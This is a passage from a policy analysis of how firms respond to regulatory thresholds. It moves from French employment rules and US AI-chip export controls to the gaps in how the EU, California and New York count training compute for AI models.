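Suppose 100 firms that would each have 55 employees all declare 49. If they really stayed small, these firms are missing 600 jobs and what those workers would have produced there, but no jobs are missing if the firms only declared a false number. The cost of compliance is also lower than it seems, because a firm without a works council does not pay for one. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not filed the legally required election report, so non-compliance extended well beyond the peak.

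The growth figures fit this account. Firms just below 50 were two to three times as likely as other firms to declare no change in size from year to year, but their actual workforces grew about as much as those of firms above the threshold. Ten years later, firms that had under-declared were almost as likely as others to be above 50 in both sets of records. Under-declaring seems to have postponed the obligations by a few years for many firms.

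The rules still cost firms something. Profit per employee was about €6,400 a year at firms declaring 40 to 49 employees and €5,300 at firms declaring 50 or more, a difference of €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, which mostly transfer money from owners to staff. The €40,000 estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error. They put a council's budget, 0.2% of the payroll, at €29,000, but their own wage data imply a payroll of about €1.45 million, of which 0.2% is €2,900. With that correction, the two obligations explain about €30,000, or slightly more than half of the difference.

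Actual growth varied slightly less among firms just below the threshold than among those above it, which suggests that a few firms also held back their actual hiring. Askenazy and colleagues do not replace the 3.4% estimate and say only that the cost might be smaller. The difference has mattered politically because the French government used such estimates to justify a 2019 law that softened the thresholds.

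### Why the kind of response matters more for a safety rule

Tax economists can sometimes ignore these disputes, because Feldstein argued that the total response is enough to calculate the cost of a tax, provided the income does not reappear under another tax. That reasoning fails when a rule exists to prevent harm. Suppose a law requires safeguards at any plant that stores 100 tonnes or more of a dangerous chemical. Each tonne stored without them causes an expected $100,000 of harm a year, and the safeguards prevent 60% of it. Without the law, one plant would store 102 tonnes and another 200.

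| What the plant does | Yearly harm, 102-tonne plant | Yearly harm, 200-tonne plant |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | $4.1 million | $8.0 million |
| Really cuts to 99 tonnes, without safeguards | $9.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Falsely reports 99 tonnes, without safeguards | $10.2 million | $20.0 million |

The register shows 99 tonnes in both of the last two rows, even though the real cut halves the danger at the larger plant and the false report doesn't reduce it.

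The false report also misleads everyone who relies on the register. A fire brigade may prepare for the wrong accident, much as window dressing can lead regulators to assign capital to the wrong banks.

For the smaller plant, the real cut is barely better than the lie, because it removes 3% of the danger but also frees the plant from safeguards that would have removed 60%. This case may be common, because firms slightly above a threshold have the strongest reason to make a real cut. The carmaker that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon is in the same position. Small cuts do more good if the danger rises abruptly near the threshold, but legislators often choose a round number for convenience.

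The French rules have a different purpose. They require a works council at 50 employees, but hiring a fiftieth employee isn't dangerous, so a firm that really stays at 49 prevents no harm and may leave someone without a job. If the firm instead hires that person and lies about its size, the job exists but the staff are denied their works council.

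## What happened when export controls set performance limits on AI chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits. These limits apply to chips rather than to the models trained on them, but they are closer to a compute threshold than any tax is. The US government has revised them several times, so it is possible to compare how firms responded to each version.

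### The limits of 2022

China has placed its largest orders for foreign AI chips with Nvidia, an American company. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). The order also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia was already thinking about substitutes. It said it could lose about $400 million of sales that quarter, partly because Chinese customers might not want its "alternative product offerings" (Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022)).

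In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, followed with the general rule. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance reached a fixed level and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a figure given in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Connection speed matters because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

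The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that failed either one was exempt. Nvidia's A800 and H800, made for China, had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100 but slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year or so before the bureau restricted them.

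### The revision of 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed from the test. It kept the performance limit but expressed it as a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip at or above 4,800 needed a licence, however slowly it connected to other chips.

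The bureau also wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*), so it added a limit on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer divides the design into three smaller chips, each has a performance of 1,600 but still has a density of 6, so each needs a licence. The density limit works like a labour law that counts companies under common ownership as one employer.

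According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier covered weaker chips with a performance score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. The bureau said some chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Exporters had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the main limit, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

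Nvidia responded with the H20. The table shows roughly how far each chip was from the limits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch figures that give 750 H100s a combined performance of about 12 million, or about 16,000 each. The other figures in the table apply ChinaTalk's conversion rates to the H100's 16,000.

| Chip | Approximate performance | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
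|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted | Restricted, about 5% above 4,800 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed, because of its slower connections | Restricted, about 5% above 4,800 |
| H100 | 16,000 | Restricted | Restricted, at more than three times 4,800 |
| H800 | 16,000 | Allowed, because of its slower connections | Restricted, at more than three times 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Not yet on sale | Allowed, at half of 4,800 and very close to the lower limit of 2,400 |

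A chip with a performance score just under 2,400 also needs an area of about 750 square millimetres to keep its performance density below 3.2. The H20 therefore had to be a large chip with little arithmetic performance for its size. But neither limit applied to memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads stored data. Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of bandwidth, which is especially useful for inference, when a trained model answers questions. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

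### Controls from 2025 to late 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described the H20 as a product Nvidia had "explicitly designed to comply" with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025), which shows the risk of designing a chip to fall just below a limit that the government can move.

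The government then reversed its policy. In July 2025 it signalled that it might allow H20 sales, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026 the bureau began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States and capping shipments to China at 50% of the quantity sold to American customers.

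By then Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Two days later a new American rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in other countries.

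### Buying before the limit arrives

People can change the timing of a transaction to avoid a new rule only if they have some warning. American investors in 1986 knew months ahead that the tax on capital gains would rise, but the August 2022 export order took effect at once. Chinese buyers could only guess when the next restriction would come.

Some companies seem to have correctly anticipated new restrictions in early 2025. heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) reports that Chinese orders for the H20 rose in the months before the April restriction, and that many companies expected the new administration to act. But it also attributes the orders to demand for chips to run models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

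Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. That is about 25% of all the H20s China imported before the restriction, or roughly 56,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. Buyers must have brought forward fewer purchases than this, because they would have bought some of these chips that quarter anyway.

Early buying also has a more lasting effect here than early selling did in 1986, because a company that buys a chip before a ban can use it for years afterwards.

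### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they can access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this its most uncertain estimate. The largest share of this capacity is in Southeast Asian data centres.

Whether this was legal is disputed. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that keeps the chips and sells only their computing time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because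 the provider ships nothing to the user.

The rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a total performance of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. It adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading work over several sites. Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

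The bureau now says the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The rentals were legal avoidance if the bureau is wrong and illegal if it is right. Even if they were illegal, an openly declared rental would not be evasion on John Kay's definition, because nobody concealed anything. A Chinese company in 2024 had no reliable way to find out whether its rental was legal.

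The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because it had a backlog of other customers. Both could be right, since the forecast may count lost sales to some buyers but not the sales to others that would replace them.

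### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025)). Two later studies extend the count to the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

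Both later studies built on the CNAS work, so the estimates are not independent. A single case can also shift them. ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of smuggling, then estimated the total by assuming what share of smuggling comes to light. Its central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. Because the 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion, the estimate isn't independent evidence that chip buyers evade about as much as taxpayers do.

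Smuggling increased after the restrictions on the H20, as one would expect if buyers who lose a legal route turn to an illegal one. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing capacity tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase in capacity came from Nvidia's newer, much faster Blackwell chips, which smugglers would probably have wanted even if the H20 had remained legal.

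### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Domestic production is the clearest real response because it requires new designs, factories and software. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), of which Huawei accounts for about 700,000.

Even this figure may include some evasion. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is believed to have illicitly made Huawei's best available chip, the Ascend 910C. The post puts that chip at 60% of an H100, while ChinaTalk's conversion implies 77%, so the size of the domestic supply is also uncertain. Export controls did not cause all of that supply. Beijing blocked American chips that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests that it would have promoted domestic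 chips even without the controls.

A developer with too few chips can also try to train a model with less computation. This is a real response if the shortage caused it, but developers everywhere want cheaper training, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. Some Chinese developers may have relied on this approach less than their official chip supply suggests. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. The US has never allowed the sale of those chips to China, but the patterns would look the same whether a developer had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

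### Is a redesigned chip a real response?

The H800 is physically different from the H100, so by the definition used for taxes it counts as a real response, like a car re-engineered to use slightly less fuel to meet a fuel-economy limit. But judged by the rule's purpose, which was to deny China computing power for advanced AI, the H800 was close to avoidance. It had the same arithmetic performance as the H100. Its slower connections made large training runs less efficient, but ChinaTalk considers both it and the A800 "barely downgraded".

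The H20 is harder to classify as a real response or as avoidance, because that depends on what the buyer uses it for. It has about 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100, which is a large real cut for training. For inference, ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore equivalent to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but to 1.5 million or more for inference.

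The April 2025 restriction covered memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 so useful. Before each change in what the government measured, Nvidia had kept the performance that the existing test did not measure. A redesign is more likely to be a real response when the test covers everything that makes the chip useful for the purpose that worries the government.

### Do the sizes match Slemrod's ranking?

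The estimates for chips give a different order from the ranking, which runs from timing down to real activity.

| Response | Kind | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Buying H20s early in 2025 | Retiming | Fewer than 56,000 |
| Redesigned chips | Between real and avoidance | About 400,000 |
| Smuggling | Evasion | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) or 660,000 (Epoch AI) |
| Chinese chips | Mostly real | About 904,000 |
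| Renting abroad | Avoidance, if legal | About 1.03 million |

The figure for redesigned chips combines the A800, H800 and H20 with the MI308X, a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

Retiming comes last in the table, although the ranking puts it first. However, the table covers only one episode, and buyers had no announced date to plan around. If renting abroad was legal, it counts as avoidance, and avoidance is then larger than the real response, which is consistent with the ranking. But the ranges for renting and for Chinese chips overlap so much that the true order could easily be the reverse. If the table measured usefulness for inference, redesigned chips might come first.

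The figures also measure how much computing power China obtained from each source, not how much each source grew because of the controls. Measuring that growth would require a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, which bunching estimates include and these figures don't. Some Chinese companies would have rented servers in Malaysia anyway, to serve customers there. Slemrod also ranked the choices of a single group, taxpayers, whereas with chips the American manufacturer redesigned its product, Chinese customers rented servers or smuggled chips, and the Chinese government promoted domestic suppliers.

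The quickest response was legal. Within months of the 2022 rule, firms redesigned their chips, changing them only as much as the rule required. Large-scale smuggling probably began in 2024, after the 2023 revision had restricted the redesigned A800 and H800. Huawei's main AI chips also went into production in 2024.

### A ban is different from a duty

Export controls are a harsher test than most compute thresholds will be. A Chinese company usually can't get a restricted chip legally by meeting extra conditions, so it may be willing to pay almost the full value of the chip to get round the rule. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

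A compute threshold normally imposes duties rather than a ban, so a developer has no financial reason to spend more on getting round it than those duties would cost. Expensive responses such as smuggling and building a domestic chip industry should therefore be rarer than under export controls. Developers are more likely to make small product changes, as Nvidia did with the A800, because these can be worthwhile even when compliance is fairly cheap.

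## Which legal routes around a compute threshold do current definitions leave open?

The main compute thresholds in law are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A developer can legally avoid or postpone the duties these thresholds trigger in several ways, such as releasing a model before the rules apply or building it from an existing one. How well each way works depends on what the law counts as training compute and whom it treats as the model's developer.

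| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
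| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defended thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools"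 and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Newsom signed SB 53 later in 2025.

The EU's lower threshold now covers many more models than it did at first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts about 20 models above it at the end of 2024. In April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the European Commission, which enforces these rules, had not committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

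The official text of the AI Act, including amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Those amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems but not the ones for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). A week later, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

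### The EU can look past the number

The EU places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

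This power makes every way of staying below 10^25 FLOP less effective, but developers still have an incentive to stay below it. The Commission has to notice a smaller model and make the case for applying the duties to it, whereas the developer of a larger model has to make the case for being exempted. California's SB 53 has no such second test, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is.

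Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't started. It can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing, for example with actual or forecast test results, that the model won't be among the most advanced. Planned safety measures don't count as an argument, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

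This route should become easier to use over time. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of the notification, so the standard rises as AI improves. The 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

Two other definitions affect which developers have a reason to stay below the threshold. It applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission excludes those that are competent only at narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are also exempt from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Crossing 10^25 FLOP therefore adds more requirements for them than for a company that sells access to its model.

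### What goes into the total

The Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on its guidelines, although they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

For many large language models, most of the total comes from a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

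Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold.

Whether the model crosses the threshold can then depend on what else the developer has to count. Suppose the developer also used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text, and kept only the best 1 trillion. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so this took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the discarded text too, because the selection depended on it, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If only the kept text counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24.

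The same text would add nothing to the total if it were publicly accessible. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell synthetic public text from the rest of what they collect. As worded, the exception also covers text that a developer generated and published itself.

Training with less precise numbers does not lower the compute total under the Commission's definition, which counts every operation equally. Developers increasingly use them because chips can process them faster, which saves time and money. The American export controls on chips, by contrast, adjust for precision.

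Developers may use any method of estimation, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The margin exists because developers often have to estimate before training is complete. A developer that already knows its total may not subtract 30% from it, because that would be a false report and therefore evasion.

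SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It doesn't explain how to treat generated text or discarded training runs, so developers in California have more room to choose a favourable reading.

### How much of a project should count?

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, wanted to settle such questions before developers had a reason to exploit them. They proposed seven principles:

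1. Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on a project.
2. Leave out resources that others have made openly available for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Let cost and compute each trigger the rules independently.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

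Casper and colleagues' first principle conflicted with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies. These were the only earlier guidelines they knew of. By their account, the Forum recommended counting only the end-to-end training of the final model and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of development. Casper and colleagues objected that a developer could then move much of a project into the exempt activities, but they agreed that developers should be able to use estimates.

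The Commission's guidelines, which came later, adopt parts of both positions.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training several versions and keeping the best | Count | Unclear |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Leave out |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another | Count | Leave out |
| Starting from another developer's free, open model | Leave out | Count |
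| Training a model only to refuse criminal requests | Leave out | Count |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Leave out | Leave out |

The first row is unclear because the Commission counts compute used for discarded text but not for experiments whose only benefit is what researchers learn from them. Several trial versions of a model could fall under either rule.

Neither approach is stricter on every point. Casper and colleagues exempt safety training so that a threshold doesn't discourage it, but they admit that safety work and capability work are hard to separate, so they would require developers to justify each exemption in their reports. The Commission avoids the problem by counting any compute that directly changes a model's parameters, even if it is meant to make the model safer.

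SB 1047 would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, a model could have exceeded the compute threshold but cost too little to be covered. Casper and colleagues' sixth principle would close this gap by covering any model that exceeded either threshold.

### The price of DeepSeek-V3

Casper and colleagues' main example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that it cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model, whose outputs the company had used to improve V3. They conclude that the real cost was much higher.

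DeepSeek was more candid in its technical report than this criticism suggests. It calculated the $5.576 million by pricing 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed $2 an hour, and it stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was accurate for what it covered, but readers often mistook it for the cost of the whole project.

The teacher model is probably not the biggest omission either. DeepSeek used R1's outputs only in the final stage of V3's training, which took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours. It also built the published version of R1 on V3's base model, so adding the two models' totals would count the same base training twice. A rule that includes teacher models needs a way to avoid this double counting.

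The choice of scope would probably not have mattered for the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The omitted work would have had to triple that total to bring the model over the threshold. Counting rules matter most for developers who are close to a threshold, like the avoiders in the earlier example of firms that differ in size.

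### Releasing a model before the rules apply

The EU gave developers a reason to release models early. Those with a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a model released later, even if it was trained before that date, the duties applied at once, although the Commission could not impose fines during the first year.

The advantage can extend to later versions, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An updated version of a model from July 2025 may therefore keep the 2027 deadline, unless the developer trains a new base model for it.

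Developers can no longer use this route for new models, and it mainly let them delay compliance. Those who used it must eventually comply, whereas the American investors who sold their shares in December 1986 kept the lower tax rate permanently. However, developers are permanently exempt from retraining an older model, or recovering information about its training data, if this would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

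California has no comparable grace period, but it requires developers to publish a report on a model only when they release a new or substantially modified one. Models released before 2026 therefore needed no report unless the developer later modified them substantially.

### Continuing to train an existing model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model its general abilities, and fine-tuning then adjusts it using a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, so it rarely decides whether a model crosses a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos were concerned about the exception, in which a developer takes a model just below the threshold and keeps training it on general data.

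In the EU, a developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold. The AI Act's preamble defines the total as cumulative (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*), and the Commission includes every method intended to improve the model before release. Executive Order 14110 left open whether fine-tuning counts. SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have fine-tuned a smaller model past that figure without the bill applying, a gap that SB 53 closed.

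Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They based this on how a model's prediction errors shrink with more compute. Errors vary by about 1% by chance, so they looked for a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute.

This identifies when extra training has a measurable effect, not when it makes a model dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the model's original compute, which their 15% rule would not count. The rule would also change the status of few models, because 15% more compute would bring a model to 10^26 operations only if it started above about 8.7 × 10^25.

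The EU applies a different test when one company fine-tunes another's model. The Commission normally treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model had systemic risk, the second company then also takes on the heavier duties for such models. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

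The Commission set the bar high so that the many people who make small changes to existing models don't become responsible for them. But the test fits poorly with a threshold based on cumulative compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unconnected company continues the training with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the second company used only 31% as much compute as the first, so it would not normally count as the provider, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. If one company had done all the training, the heavier duties would apply.

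The Commission could still hold the second company responsible, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the actual test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the original training run counts toward its compute threshold when a different company carried it out.

### Learning from a stronger model

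Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related methods can reduce the necessary compute by up to about ten times. In the related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, a new model that learns by trial and reward starts with help from one that is already trained. The savings in the studies they cite vary widely:

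- The best distilled language models in one comparison matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.
- A kickstarted model reached the level of one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps.
- Reincarnated models needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier model, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

They offered two remedies. One was to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. The other was to lower the threshold tenfold for models made in this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 operations in the United States.

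The second remedy would catch many modest models. A student trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP that saves 60% of the compute is equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower threshold would cover that student, even though an ordinary model of that size falls well below the EU's normal threshold. The first remedy depends less on an uncertain estimate, but the student's developer would have to know how much compute went into the teacher, which another company may keep secret.

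The Commission adopted neither. Its guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. They add only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and only if those outputs are private. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its private outputs took 10^24, and training the student took 4 × 10^24. The student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the two models together used 5.5 × 10^25.

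A developer that distils its own model may still be unable to use this route. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model. On that reading, the distilled model would have the same status as the original. But the rule on counting compute seems to treat the two as separate models, and the guidelines don't specify which rule takes precedence.

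Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that sells the student but never releases the teacher. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before their release. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it supplies to others. Producing training data for a commercial student might count as such a use, so it is unclear whether the definition covers the teacher.

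California's law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, released or not, so it would cover the developer of an unreleased teacher model above 10^26 operations. It has no rule that extends this coverage to a student model distilled from it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

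### Enlarging a smaller model

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training the larger version. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of that size from scratch.

They identified two gaps in the law. The first arises if regulators count the original training and the later training separately, since each could be below a threshold that the sum exceeds. They thought the EU already closed this gap by counting cumulative compute, and the Commission has since confirmed that a developer that starts with an existing model's parameters must include the compute that produced them. If the original model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the later training took 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25.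 The same rule applies to a developer that merges the parameters of several models into one.

The second gap remains because an expanded model that saves half the compute might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP and be as capable as an ordinary model trained with 1.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

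There is a good argument against a special threshold for expansion. Halving training compute is equivalent to about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress at the rate given earlier. A regulator that lowers the threshold for expansion would have to explain why it does not do so for every other improvement in training. Lowering the general threshold would treat all these improvements alike, but it would also cover models that use none of them.

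### Dividing the work between companies

Splitting a company is less useful for avoiding a compute threshold than for avoiding an employee threshold. If two companies each do half the training of one model, the model's total training compute is still the sum of both halves.

In the EU, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that hires a contractor to train its model is therefore the provider, and if several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually responsible. Fine-tuning by a contractor on the provider's behalf also counts as the provider's own. The gap is therefore limited to companies that are independent of each other, such as the two in the earlier example with 8 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

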